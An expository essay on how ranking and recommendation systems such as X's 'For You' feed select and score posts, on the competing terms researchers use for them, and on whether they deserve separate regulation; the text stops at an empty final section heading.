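# Algorithmic Amplification: Ranking and Recommendation Systems as a Distinct Object of Study and Regulation

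## How ranking systems choose what people see

A ranking system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a much larger set. Ranking systems produce social media feeds, film suggestions on streaming services, "customers also bought" rows in online shops and search engine results. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the core task as choosing among the items that remain after a service has removed the ineligible ones. Content moderation is the work of deciding what may stay on the service, and labelling or restricting it. Ranking then determines which of the permitted items each person sees, which on a large service is a tiny fraction of them.

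A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. Most large social networks instead open on a feed that uses engagement-based ranking, which orders items by the predicted chance that the user will click, watch, reply or share. X, formerly Twitter, offers the clearest view of how this works because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed, first in 2023 and several times since. However, *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found 13 places in the 2025 release where the running system depended on a model, list or setting that X had left out. It also notes that outsiders cannot confirm that the published code is the code in use.

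### From millions of items to about a thousand

A ranking system starts from an inventory, which is all the items it could show a given user at a given moment. For X's main feed, that is roughly every recent post on the service. Inventories differ in who can add to them. Anyone can put up a web page that Google may list, while the BBC commissions or makes whatever its iPlayer service recommends (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023, *What's the Difference Between Search and Recommendation?*).

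Running a large model over millions of posts each time somebody opens an app would be slow and expensive, so a cheaper step called candidate generation first reduces the number of posts. Li and Gao (2026) report in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that X's system gathered about 1,500 candidates per request in 2023, about half of them from accounts the user followed. Bekavac and Mayer give 1,700 for the 2025 version.

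In the description that X (2026) published with its code, the candidates come from two main sources. One is a store of recent posts by followed accounts. The other is a search of everybody else's posts, which uses a pair of neural networks. One network turns the user's traits and past behaviour into a list of numbers, and the other turns each post into a list of the same length. The system multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and a higher total means a better match. The search is quick enough to run over a huge collection because a service can compute the posts' lists in advance.

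X then filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and anything from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

### The score

A larger model then predicts what the user would do with each remaining candidate. X's description names 15 actions. Most are positive, such as liking, replying, reposting or lingering, but the list also includes "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an unsigned guide to the code X released in August 2026, the model was by then making about sixty separate predictions. Facebook makes similar predictions. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* page lists the chance that a user will scroll past a post, based partly on how often the user has quickly scrolled past the same friend's posts in the last seven days. For recommended posts, Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* page includes the chance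 that the user will take a screenshot.

Each prediction is a probability, a number between 0 and 1. To get from many predictions to one ranking, the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here p₁ might be the chance of a like and w₁ the weight on likes. A service might predict only likes and replies, and score a post as the chance of a like plus 15 times the chance of a reply. Post A is a pleasant photograph and post B is an argument.

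| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 15 | Score with reply weight 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.13 |

The argument ranks above the photograph when the reply weight is 15 and below it when the weight is 2. The order flips at exactly 5, where both posts score 0.25. The available posts and the model's predictions about this user are the same in each case.

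Li and Gao distinguish the probabilities, which are forecasts that can be right or wrong, from the weights, which reflect the platform's own judgment of how much each reaction is worth. In X's 2023 code, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a retweet 1.0 and a like 0.5. The weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply to 5.0. In July 2026, Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, reported that X had begun to favour posts from people who follow each other. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X does this through a bonus of 15 on the reply weight for original posts by such "mutuals", so a mutual's post gains a lot if the model predicts that the user will reply and very little otherwise.

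The weights also keep changing. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who follows the releases, put the weight on "not interested" at −43.2 in August 2026 and −55.72 by early December.

These weights multiply the predicted probabilities that one particular viewer will take each action, and the formula never counts the likes or reports a post already has. A claim that spread after the August release, that one report cancels 468 likes, misread the weights of −234 on reports and 0.5 on likes. A one in a thousand chance that this viewer will report the post lowers its score by 0.234, about as much as a 47% chance of a like would raise it. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* also cites an explanation in the code that rare actions need big weights or they would never affect the total. Each weight is therefore part value judgment and part correction for rarity, and an outsider can't cleanly separate the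 two.

Changing the weights can matter less in practice than the two-post example suggests. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 ranking system and ran it on a collection of posts about the 2024 US election. When they swapped in the 2026 weights, the new order correlated with the old one at 0.995. A likely reason is that posts that draw replies tend to draw likes as well, whereas posts A and B were chosen as exceptions to this pattern.

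Li and Gao found that adding the predictions together had more effect than the weights assigned to them. In a sum, a high chance of a quick like can make up for a low chance of a considered reply. When they tried a rule that shrinks a post's whole score if it is predicted to get few replies or quotes, the share of exposure going to posts that linked to low-credibility sites fell by about 8%. They also tested 2,083 alternative sets of weights with the ordinary sum, and about three quarters widened the gap they were trying to close. This was a simulation with no live users, and about 97% of the posts in the collection had no credibility label, but it is decent evidence that the form of the formula is a design choice in its own right.

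### After the score

Ranking systems adjust posts' scores before choosing what to show. X lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the second post keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on to a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. Adjustments like these are a form of demotion, which means showing an item less, or lower down, without removing it. Another step accepts some lower-scoring posts for the sake of variety, so that near-identical posts don't fill the screen.

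The system then runs safety checks. It picks 50 posts but shows only 35, which leaves room to drop those that fail. Twenty-six of the checks apply only to authors the user doesn't follow, on the reasoning that a mistaken spam label does more harm when it hides something the user asked for. A post can therefore reach its author's followers but no one else.

X adds advertisements last, which can change the order of ordinary posts because it moves those posts to keep advertisements away from sensitive material.

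### What the system shows, it learns from

The model that predicts likes and replies learned from records of earlier likes and replies, which exist only for posts that the service showed to somebody. The current ranking therefore produces the data that trains later models.

A ranking system can underrate an item that few people have seen. If a video would please one viewer in ten and is shown to ten people, there is about a 35% chance (0.9 to the tenth power) that none of them likes it. A system that took this result at face value would put the chance of a like at zero and stop showing the video, so it would never collect the views that could correct the mistake. Real models also draw on what they know of similar videos and similar people, but the problem is serious enough that services use some of their space for exploration, which means showing items whose appeal they don't yet know. X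 can lift one little-seen post from a small account to around the fifteenth or sixteenth place in a feed, and YouTube has a "New to you" section.

People also adapt to ranking systems. If replies carry a large weight, some authors will write posts designed to attract replies, and the next model will train on the resulting data. According to Mick, X added labels for such posts in November 2026. The stated effect was that predicted replies no longer count towards these posts' ranking, but Mick could not confirm that this part was live. Such feedback loops are also one reason it is hard to measure algorithmic amplification, the extra exposure an item gets from a ranking system compared with a stated baseline.

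### Feeds, "up next" and search

Ranking systems are usually classified by how much the user asks for. Explicit signals are the user's requests, such as a search term, a subscription or a followed account. Implicit signals are the user's past behaviour, such as what they watched, how long they lingered and what they skipped. Profiling is predicting a person's interests from data about their past behaviour or traits, and a personalised feed is one whose selection or order depends on profiling.

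YouTube's homepage relies mostly on what the user has watched. Its "Up next" suggestions combine that history with the video now playing, which the user chose, and its search relies mostly on the words the user typed. Stray and colleagues stress that all three use both the user's history and the user's direct input, in different proportions. A feed takes account of subscriptions, for example, and YouTube's search results depend in part on the searcher's history. Google Maps combines a typed query with the phone's location, and Spotify extends a playlist using both the songs already on it and a guess about the listener's taste.

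A file search in Google Drive mostly matches the search term, while TikTok's "For You" feed runs mainly on implicit signals such as viewing time. Between these extremes, it is often unclear whether somebody asked for an item. Stray and colleagues give the example of a person who joins a Facebook group where members often share bad medical advice. Joining the group may or may not count as asking to see that advice.

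### From mail filters to language models

Early ranking systems relied heavily on explicit signals, such as notes and ratings. In 1992 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center described Tapestry, a mail system that let readers attach notes to messages and filter on their colleagues' notes. They called the approach collaborative filtering. Two years later GroupLens applied a similar approach to Usenet, a network of public discussion groups. Readers rated articles from one to five, and the software predicted how a reader would rate a new article from the ratings of people who had agreed with that reader before. Online shops took up the idea later in the decade. Amazon compared products instead of people, so if many customers had bought the same two items, a buyer of one would see the other.

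Purchases, clicks and viewing times are far more plentiful than ratings, and over the following years ranking systems came to rely on them more. Facebook opened its News Feed in 2006, gathering friends' updates on one page so that users didn't have to visit each profile. As friend lists grew, the company had to choose which updates came first. In 2012 YouTube switched the goal of its recommendations from views to watch time. The old goal had favoured videos with misleading titles, even if viewers gave up after five seconds. TikTok, which spread worldwide from 2018, barely needs to know whom a user follows. One video fills the screen at a time, so each swipe gives a fairly clean measurement of interest, and a new user who follows nobody soon has a personalised feed.

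The newest change is the use of language-model technology in ranking. X's 2023 ranking model used several thousand features describing the user, the author and the post. The version X released in 2026 uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from its language model Grok. X says that it has removed every hand-engineered feature and that the model works from the user's record of likes, replies and shares. The model still predicts engagement, while separate components read the posts themselves, for example to detect spam. Bekavac and Mayer quote Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, saying that the company is working on merging language models with the recommendation systems behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

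Engineers disagree about how far generative models should replace the separate stages of a ranking system. *TGR* (2026), a technical report from an industrial team, describes moving from those stages to a single model that generates the whole list of items at once. X, by contrast, scores each post independently of the other candidates. A system that generates the whole list may have no table of weights for outsiders to read. *The Case Against Generation for Retrieval* (2026) argues that generating recommendations still takes too much computation at web scale, and that language models do better in their older role of turning users and items into lists of numbers for candidate generation.

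*MetaStrategy* (2026) describes a compromise that the Chinese shopping site Taobao has tried on its homepage. A language model writes a short set of instructions for the ranking software, including how much weight to give different goals and rules for what to show in which positions. It does this outside the live ranking step, so shoppers don't wait for it. In a seven-day test on randomly chosen users, the value of transactions rose by 2.83%. The score is still weighted, but the language model now sets some of the weights and can vary them by shopper.

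## What researchers have called these systems

Researchers have used at least nine names for ranking systems, or for some larger group that contains them. Few are synonyms. Some exclude search engines, one includes credit scoring, and another covers both the software and users who share posts. Anyone who asks whether ranking systems form a separate category has to choose one of these names or coin another.

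### Filtering

The early names come from attempts to cope with too much mail. "Information filtering" was already in wide use when Belkin and Croft tried to define it in *Information filtering and information retrieval* (1992). They described a filtering system as one that compares a stream of incoming documents with a profile of what a person or group wants over the long term. They noted that filtering often implies removing things from the stream, as a junk mail filter does, instead of finding things in it. *GroupLens*, the 1994 paper on the Usenet rating system, describes the "kill file", a crude filter that hid all further articles by any author a user listed in it.

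Belkin and Croft compared filtering with information retrieval, the field behind search engines. Retrieval starts with a one-off query to a fairly fixed collection, and researchers in that field assume that the query states the person's need imperfectly. Filtering repeatedly selects items for the same person from a changing stream, and its designers assume that a profile can describe that person's interests correctly. Yet they concluded that the two are almost the same process at an abstract level, since both match a description of a need against descriptions of texts, so the distinction between feeds and search already looked weak in 1992.

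The term "collaborative filtering" appeared in the same December 1992 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine, in a paper on the Xerox mail system Tapestry. In *Using Collaborative Filtering to Weave an Information Tapestry*, Goldberg, Nichols and colleagues (1992) explained that Tapestry's filters could use replies as well as readers' notes. A reader with no time for a busy newsgroup could ask for every message that Smith, Jones or O'Brien had replied to. A reply already served as a sign of interest, as it does in X's scoring formula, but in Tapestry the reader chose whose replies counted. Users could also search with these records, for example to find documents on a subject with at least three endorsements. A newsgroup could have many moderators, and each reader could decide whose selection to see.

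The name describes where the signals come from, which is other people. It leaves out software that looks only at the items themselves.

### Recommending

In *Recommender Systems*, Resnick and Varian (1997) preferred "recommender system" to "collaborative filtering" as the more general term, for two reasons. The people whose opinions feed the system may not be collaborating with those who receive its recommendations, and the two groups may not know of each other. The system may also suggest especially interesting items, in addition to identifying items to filter out. Their definition still required people to supply recommendations, which the software then combined and passed to suitable recipients, so it would have excluded a program that suggested films by genre alone.

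In *The Baptism of "Recommender Systems"* (2026), an essay for the Dutch research centre 4TU.Ethics, the philosopher Alexandru Mateescu attributes the success of the name "recommender system" partly to its flexibility, because it could also cover systems that compare the content of items. By the closing stages of the Netflix Prize, a $1 million contest to improve the company's film suggestions, *Communications of the ACM* reported that the name had largely replaced "collaborative filtering".

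Mateescu objects that the word "recommendation" makes influence sound like friendly advice, and has a point. A video that starts playing by itself and fills the screen is not a recommendation in the ordinary sense. But Mateescu's alternatives, which include "persuasion engines" and "preference shapers", assume too much influence. "Preference shaper", for example, presupposes that a feed changes people's preferences, which is a question for research.

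### Relevance, selection and gatekeeping

*The Relevance of Algorithms* (Gillespie, 2014) describes the public role of search engines, social media and recommendation systems, and groups them together as "public relevance algorithms". The term also covers lists of trending topics, which a service can compile without profiling anyone. These lists tell people what the public is talking about, and so help shape the public's idea of itself. Gillespie came to the subject through research on how platforms handle "bad content", and was troubled by techniques that quietly steer some users away from questionable material while others can still see it. The concept has therefore included demotion from the start.

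Communication researchers at the University of Zurich chose "algorithmic selection". Latzer, Hollnbuchner and colleagues (2016), in *The economics of algorithmic selection on the Internet*, applied it to the many kinds of software that shape daily life from behind the scenes. Just and Latzer (2016), in *Governance by Algorithms*, defined it as the "automated assignment of relevance to certain selected pieces of information". They drew on a survey of more than 80 internet services, which they sorted into nine types:

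- search
- news aggregation
- surveillance
- forecasting, including predictive policing
- filtering of spam and of material unsuitable for children
- recommendation
- scoring, including credit scoring
- automated writing
- allocation, meaning advertising and share trading

Under this definition, a ranking system is one of many kinds of system, with no special reason to treat it separately. *Governance by and of Algorithms on the Internet* (2020) still groups searches, predictions, recommendations and scoring together. The definition identifies an operation that all these services share, but it doesn't distinguish being refused a loan from seeing a post in third place instead of first.

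*Modelling Contemporary Gatekeeping* (Wallace, 2017) traces the term "gatekeeping" to the psychologist Kurt Lewin, who in 1947 used it for the series of decisions by which food reaches the family table. In 1950 David Manning White applied it to a newspaper editor choosing stories. *Algorithmic Gatekeeping for Professional Communicators* (Van Dalen, 2023) defines algorithmic gatekeeping as the influence of automated procedures on how information becomes news, from selecting it to writing and scheduling it. This definition covers a newsroom's own software as well as YouTube's, but excludes shopping recommendations and most music recommendations.

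Wallace's model has four types of gatekeeper: journalists, amateurs, professionals who communicate on behalf of an organisation, and algorithms. A person who shares an article is a gatekeeper for their own circle. The model is useful for following one story from a newspaper to Facebook and back, but much less useful for working out how much the ranking software contributed. Van Dalen accepts this, arguing that so many actors now interact that their separate effects are hard to isolate.

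### Curation and attention

Gillespie was also an early user of the word "curation". Helmond's *Notes from #MIT8* records his talk "Curation by Algorithm", which placed algorithms within the broader work of content moderation. Kazaryan (2025), in *I Built This Algo Brick by Brick*, uses "algorithmic curation" for software that filters, ranks, recommends, deprioritises or removes posts, and treats "algorithmic amplification" as a synonym. Kazaryan, a lawyer, argues that curation is an editorial choice, and that the free speech clause of the US Constitution protects it as it protects a newspaper's choice of what to print. Using one term for removal and ranking makes that argument easier, since whatever protects a decision to delete a post then seems to protect a decision to rank it.

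The philosopher Seth Lazar distinguishes moderation from curation by the platform's reasons. In *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* (2024), he describes moderation as action a platform takes against somebody it believes has broken its rules. He counts it as curation when the platform holds back a post that it finds undesirable but that breaks no rule. In practice, the author of a post usually can't tell which has happened, because they see only that fewer people are reading.

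Lazar writes that platforms "distribute attention". The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who argued in 1971 that attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful. Just and Latzer likewise describe a market for attention, which software increasingly allocates. The term "attention allocation" shifts the focus from posts to people's time, and it covers search results, recommendations and the accounts that users choose to follow. Lazar adds that a platform can direct collective attention by leading many people to the same thing and letting them comment on it together. A feed that shows everyone something different may take up as many hours without producing that shared experience.

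### Amplification

Laufer and Nissenbaum, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, found that the term "algorithmic amplification" emerged in public discussion without being formally introduced. To amplify once meant to make ample. In the twentieth century, "amplifier" came to mean a device that strengthens an electrical signal. In 1956, the cybernetics pioneer W. Ross Ashby wrote of "intelligence amplification", meaning technology that extends human thinking. In discussions of social media, this hopeful sense has mostly given way to a warning about the spread of hatred and falsehood.

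Laufer and Nissenbaum call "amplification" a metaphor because the term comes from signal processing, and they attribute some of its vagueness to that origin. An engineer can measure the signals entering and leaving an amplifier, and the gain is the ratio of output to input. A post on a social network has no equivalent input before the service distributes it. To state how much the service amplified the post, a researcher has to choose one, and people disagree about what it should be.

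Laufer and Nissenbaum see risks in both wide and narrow definitions. If amplification means any reproduction of speech, it becomes hard to explain why it matters. If it means only a departure from a baseline feed, the choices built into the baseline are treated as neutral. They define amplification fairly widely, as the systematic procedures that platforms, publishers and services use to expand the reach of content, whether for everyone or for particular audiences. Algorithmic amplification relies on formal instructions, usually carried out by computers, and includes web search and dating sites.

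They also observe that people use the word both to describe and to condemn. To separate the two uses, they call amplification "problematic" when a system is unsuited to its task, especially if it displaces an established process that did the job better. Their example is a voter who believes that Donald Trump won the 2020 election because post after post in a Twitter feed confirmed it, even though a vote count with elaborate safeguards existed to settle the question.

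Lazar objects to the term "algorithmic amplification" on two grounds. First, it treats "the algorithm" as something that acts alone. Ranking software depends on the rest of the service, such as the buttons that supply its data, and users also spread some voices more than others by following, muting and blocking. If a chief executive tells engineers to boost particular accounts, it is debatable whether the result is algorithmic at all. Second, amplification needs a baseline. Compared with a private web page, every post on a large platform is amplified. A researcher could instead compare a post's reach with that of the average post, or with the reach it would have had if the platform had made no choices, but it is unclear whether the last comparison makes sense.

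Despite these complaints, Lazar keeps the word "amplification" and narrows it. A noticeboard outside a village shop amplifies every notice on it by gathering people who might read them, which Lazar calls passive amplification. Active amplification is distributing particular items to members of the audience, as if the shopkeeper carried selected notices to selected villagers. It involves filtering, which cuts the possible items to a shortlist, and ranking, which orders the shortlist. On X, these steps correspond roughly to candidate generation and scoring.

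Lazar then proposes a scale on which a post scores zero if it is on nobody's shortlist and one if it is at the top of everybody's. The scale removes the need to imagine a platform that makes no choices. However, Lazar gives no formula for the scores in between, so the scale can't rank a post that comes tenth on every shortlist against one that comes first on a tenth of them.

### Names for the opposite

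Writers call the reverse of amplification demotion, reduction, deboosting or de-amplification. Lazar describes it as moving a post down a list of possible audiences. A post may be eligible for everyone's feed, for the feeds of followers and some other people, for followers' feeds only, or for some followers' feeds. At the bottom of the list, only people who visit the author's profile can find it. X's safety checks can move a post down this list by confining it to its author's followers. "Demotion" is the better word for lowering a post's rank, and "reduction" for shrinking its audience.

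Laufer and Nissenbaum point out that when a service boosts some content, the content it neglects might be considered suppressed. This is true in a sense because screen space is limited, but by that standard nearly every post on a large service is suppressed. "Demotion" is more useful when it refers to a step that lowers a particular post or type of post, such as X's score reduction for repeated posts by one author.

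### What each name covers

The table applies the definitions to five borderline matters. It uses Wallace's model for gatekeeping, Lazar's account for attention allocation, and Laufer and Nissenbaum's definition for amplification. "As data" means the software learns from the activity but the name doesn't cover it. "Open" means the definition doesn't settle the matter.

| Name | Search | Demotion | Users' own sharing | Human editors | Advertising |
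|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information filtering | No | Removal only | No | No | Open |
| Collaborative filtering | Yes | Removal only | As data | As data | Open |
| Recommender system | Open | Removal only | As data | Open | Open |
| Relevance algorithms | Yes | Yes | As data | No | Open |
| Algorithmic selection | Yes | Open | As data | No | Yes |
| Gatekeeping | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Algorithmic curation | Yes | Yes | As data | Partly | Open |
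| Attention allocation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Open |
| Algorithmic amplification | Yes | As the opposite | Partly | Partly | Open |

Of the terms compared here, only "algorithmic selection" clearly includes advertising, although ads appear alongside ranked posts and X rearranges ordinary posts to suit the ads.

The choice of name can change what a study finds. Suppose a campaigner with 10,000 followers posts a video and 9,000 people see it. Of these, 5,000 are followers, 3,000 see it because a friend reposted it, and 1,000 see it because the service suggested it.

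In *Measuring and Understanding Amplification on Social Media Platforms*, Wisniak and Belli (2024) propose that platforms publish two measures of amplification: each prominent creator's exposure relative to their number of followers, and the share of that exposure that comes from followers. The campaigner would score 0.9 on the first and 56% on the second. Both measures combine the friends' reposts with the service's own suggestions.

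A researcher using Wallace's model would credit 3,000 of the views to the friends, as gatekeepers, though the ranking system also affected whether each repost appeared. A researcher studying curation in Kazaryan's sense would also ask why half of the followers never saw the video. If the service had withheld it from them, that decision would be a central finding. On the measures that Wisniak and Belli propose, it would appear only as a low score, much as if those followers had not used the service at the time. A law that required platforms to publish only those two figures would not reveal the decision.

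## Arguments for and against a separate category

Ranking systems deserve separate treatment only if they differ from similar systems in ways that change what a researcher should measure or a regulator should require. The closest comparisons are content moderation, software that judges people (as in lending) and software that writes text. Six arguments for a separate category recur in the literature. Most support a category, but often one wider or narrower than ranking systems.

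### Scarce attention

People can look at only a few of the available items, so showing one means leaving out another. Every way of choosing what to show favours some items over others. A service with more items than places on the screen therefore has no neutral setting, and telling it not to interfere would be pointless.

In Lazar's analogy, an authority must choose the language a community will speak, can watch how people use it, and can easily send everyone an updated version. Advice not to interfere would be useless to it, because every option is an intervention. Ovadya and Thorburn (2023), in *Bridging Systems*, formalize the idea as allocation, which means filling slots with objects, where a slot is a finite resource that an object can use up. In a feed, the slots are positions and the objects are posts. X shows 35 posts at a time, so promoting one post into that set pushes another out,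 whereas deleting a post displaces no other post.

Even a chronological feed, the obvious candidate for a neutral setting, favors accounts that post often. If a user follows 101 accounts, of which 100 post once a day and one posts 100 times, half of the user's feed will come from that one account. Daphne Keller (2021) describes another problem with chronological order in *Amplification and Its Discontents*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. If 50 accounts repost the same item, a strictly chronological feed shows it 50 times and pushes everything else down. Showing it once is better for the reader, but then the feed is no longer strictly chronological.

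Cobbe and Singh (2019), in *Regulating Recommending*, leave chronological feeds out of their category. They define recommending as a service's selection of content based on its own estimate of relevance, interest, popularity and the like, which also excludes search results that depend only on the query. Their position is consistent with there being no neutral default, since a chronological feed favours people who post often but doesn't require the service to estimate anything.

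A bigger problem with the argument from scarcity is that it applies just as well to newspaper editors. Ovadya and Thorburn accept this, and count books, news organisations and the people who run citizens' assemblies among their "attention allocators". Scarcity means that somebody has to choose, but not that choices made by software need their own rules. Cobbe and Singh offer a better reason for separate rules, which is that outsiders can't see what a personalised feed is showing everybody else, whereas anyone could switch on a television and see what a network was showing the country.

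To show why ranking matters, supporters of a separate category cite the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci's account of the 2014 protests in Ferguson, Missouri, over the police killing of Michael Brown. The protests dominated American discussion on Twitter, whose feed was still chronological. For some time they barely appeared in Facebook's News Feed, where the "ice bucket challenge", a charity stunt, was collecting more likes. The two services had different users and habits, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of ranking, but it shows how one popular subject can crowd out another without anyone deciding that it should.

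### Ranking and moderation

Moderation usually means deciding whether an item breaks a rule, and the answer is usually yes or no. Ranking scores every item, most of them lawful, to determine its position. If this distinction holds, rules written for moderation won't suit ranking. A service that removes a post can notify the author and hear an appeal, but it can't sensibly notify an author each time a post appears fortieth in somebody's feed instead of thirtieth, and the author would have no rule on which to base an appeal.

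Cobbe and Singh give another reason the difference matters. With harassment or copyright infringement, the item itself is often the problem, so removing it makes sense. In their view, a conspiracy video with a handful of viewers becomes a matter for public policy when a ranking system shows it to a large audience and surrounds it with similar videos.

The distinction between ranking and moderation is weakest for demotion. Keller cites a Facebook programme that demoted posts which fact-checkers had rated false, cutting their views by 80% on average. For the author of such a post, this is very like moderation. Gillespie classes such filtering as moderation, and Lazar notes that the legal scholar James Grimmelmann's definition of moderation is broad enough to include all curation. Lazar's own test, which depends on the platform's reasons, is little help here because outsiders rarely know them.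 The argument for a separate category therefore works for ordinary scoring but fails for demotion aimed at particular posts. A law on ranking has to specify whether such demotion counts as ranking or moderation.

### Decisions about people

When a lender's software predicts that an applicant will default, the prediction concerns one identifiable person, who knows about a rejection and can challenge it. The lender can also compare its predictions with what borrowers later did. No comparable fact settles which post should come first in a feed, and any harm in a single case tends to be too small for the person affected to notice. Individual appeals and accuracy checks, the usual remedies for unfair decisions, therefore do little for ranking.

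Lazar's *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024) similarly separates systems that mediate between people from systems that only inform a decision, such as a model that advises a judge on bail or flags a child at risk of abuse. On correct answers, Ovadya and Thorburn point out that nobody can directly observe how entertaining a post is, so engineers have to use stand-ins such as watch time.

Harm spread across a population is easy to underrate. If a change to a feed led one in every thousand users to decide against a vaccine, it would affect 10,000 people on a service with ten million users. No individual could trace the decision back to the feed, and a survey of a few hundred people would probably miss the effect. Only a comparison of large groups could detect it, which is why Cobbe and Singh want regulators to look for patterns in recommendations instead of judging single items.

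The forecasts behind a ranking can be right or wrong, like a lender's, so the claim that there is no correct answer needs qualifying. Only the weights given to those forecasts lack an agreed answer. Lenders also make value judgments, such as how much risk to accept, but almost everyone agrees that repayment matters.

The contrast does not hold when the items are themselves opportunities. Stray and colleagues warn that systems that promote job openings may discriminate if they ignore how the openings are distributed across legally protected groups. A woman who never sees an advertisement for a well-paid job loses an opportunity much as a rejected applicant does, but she doesn't find out. Harm can also build up in one person. Stray and colleagues ask whether a service that can infer a user's eating disorder should override that user's wish to watch dieting videos. The contrast justifies different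 treatment for news and entertainment feeds, but much less so for job and housing listings.

### Other people's items

A chatbot composes its answer, while a ranking system arranges things that other people have made. Authors should therefore be responsible for what they write, and the service for where it places their work. Keller compares the two to an essay and the anthology that contains it. American copyright law treats the essay and the anthology as separate works, and protects the anthologist's selection and arrangement.

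Cobbe and Singh turned this into a legal argument about the EU's E-Commerce Directive, whose liability rules the Digital Services Act has since replaced. The directive protected services from liability for other people's material when they transmitted, cached or hosted it. The EU's Court of Justice denied this protection to any service whose active role gave it knowledge of the material or control over it. A service that recommends a video usually doesn't know what the video says but does control who sees it, so Cobbe and Singh concluded that recommending fell outside all three protected activities. Italy's Supreme Court had listed filtering, selecting and promoting among the activities that could disqualify a service from protection. But Keller notes that European law had extended immunity to ranked features such as Google's AdWords, so the question was far from settled.

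The premise that the items belong to others holds for only some ranking systems. Cobbe and Singh sort them by the source of their items:

- **Open** systems draw mainly on material that the service has not chosen, as YouTube's does.
- **Curated** systems draw on a library that the service has selected or licensed, as Netflix's does.
- **Closed** systems draw on the operator's own output, such as a newspaper's personalised page of its own articles.

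They would give a new, conditional shield only to open systems, because operators of the other two kinds make or choose all the content they offer.

Generated summaries are harder to categorise. Lazar expects people to encounter more and more of each other's speech through summaries written by software, which both select and editorialise. If a system reads ten articles and writes one paragraph about them, rules for ranking would cover its choice of articles but not a false sentence it wrote.

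### Levers that need no verdict on a post

A regulator that wants to change what people see could order the removal of particular posts. It could also regulate the ranking system's objective, its weights, the tests its engineers run or the controls it gives users. Rules for the ranking system apply to every post alike, and nobody has to decide whether a given post is true or decent. If such rules work, they are a reason to treat ranking separately, since a web host has no comparable features to regulate.

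Ovadya and Thorburn distinguish four levels of optimisation: in a system's design, its learning, its scoring and the behaviour of the people who adapt to it. Their proposal, bridging-based ranking, acts mainly on the scoring, by favouring posts that people on both sides of a divide like.

Suppose post A pleases 60% of one political camp and 5% of another of equal size, while post B pleases 30% of each. Ranking by average approval puts A first, by 32.5% to 30%. A simple bridging rule, which scores each post by its approval in the less enthusiastic camp and doesn't use the post's content, puts B first, by 30% to 5%.

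However, it requires inferring from people's behaviour which camp they belong to. It also assumes a view about what public discussion is for. Stray and colleagues argue that some such view is unavoidable, since telling a service not to optimise for engagement leaves open what it should optimise for.

The effects of changing a ranking system are also hard to control. In 2018 Facebook changed its News Feed to favour "meaningful interactions" over video. According to Cobbe and Singh, engagement seems to have risen as the company hoped, but so did divisive political news and use of the "angry" reaction.

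In addition to these measures, Cobbe and Singh would make recommendations opt-in and let users exclude sources, topics or parts of their own past behaviour. They would also make services responsible for not recommending certain lawful material, including white supremacism and health disinformation, which requires someone to define and recognise that material. To soften this duty, they would give doubtful cases the benefit of the doubt and impose no liability for a single lawful post. A service that repeatedly failed would be banned from open recommending until it showed that it could comply. Their case for regulating ranking, one of the strongest, still depends partly on judgments about content.

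### Power over public communication

Lazar defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes. He argues that platforms govern public communication because they make, apply and enforce its norms. The power to govern needs a justification that covers its purposes, its procedures and the authority of whoever holds it. On this view, platforms owe the public such a justification even if their users are content and no one has shown that feeds do harm.

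He describes three ways this power works. A company has power over its users, as when a change in search results ruins a small seller. Its system also gives some users power over others, for instance by helping a harasser find an audience. Over time, power exercised through the system also changes institutions.

Cobbe and Singh describe a case of this last effect. In 2014 Facebook announced that its feed would favour video, and news publishers shifted their spending towards video. In 2018 the company reduced video's prominence, which appears to have contributed to a wave of redundancies and closures in news organisations. Facebook's share of the blame is uncertain because publishers had other financial troubles. But they had reorganised their newsrooms around a ranking decision they had no say in.

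This may be the best reason to want public oversight, but it applies to much more than ranking. Lazar's "algorithmic intermediaries" include Uber, email, cloud hosting and Aladdin, the investment platform run by the asset manager BlackRock. On social media, his account of platform power also covers moderation and basic design, such as whether users can post anonymously. At the same time, the argument does not apply to all ranking. Cobbe and Singh report that recommendations accounted for about 80% of viewing hours on Netflix and 70% of views on YouTube, yet YouTube has far more influence over public debate because anyone can use it to address the public.

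### Maps, shops, music and news

Critics object that the category groups systems with little in common. Kazaryan points out that curation orders shopping and streaming as well as social media, and compares an internet without it to a library with no catalogue, sections or staff. The typical worries also differ by field. In shopping, regulators have worried about companies favouring their own products, and the European Commission fined Google €2.4 billion for doing so. In music, the typical worry is whether artists get a fair share of listeners.

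The objection to a separate category is stronger for news. Eskens (2022), in *Regulating News Recommender Systems in Light of the Rule of Law*, argues that state regulation of how news media select and rank stories for individual readers is contrary to the rule of law and largely unnecessary. A law that treated a newspaper's website like TikTok would give officials a say in how the news is arranged.

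The usual reply is to subdivide the category. Dividing systems into open, curated and closed exempts the newspaper from most duties, but it works less well for mixed services. Cobbe and Singh class Spotify as curated, although it also carries podcasts that almost anyone can upload. Some duties may not need the subdivision. For example, Amazon and TikTok could both be required to keep records of what they recommended, while only TikTok faced rules about political material.

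### Users and design

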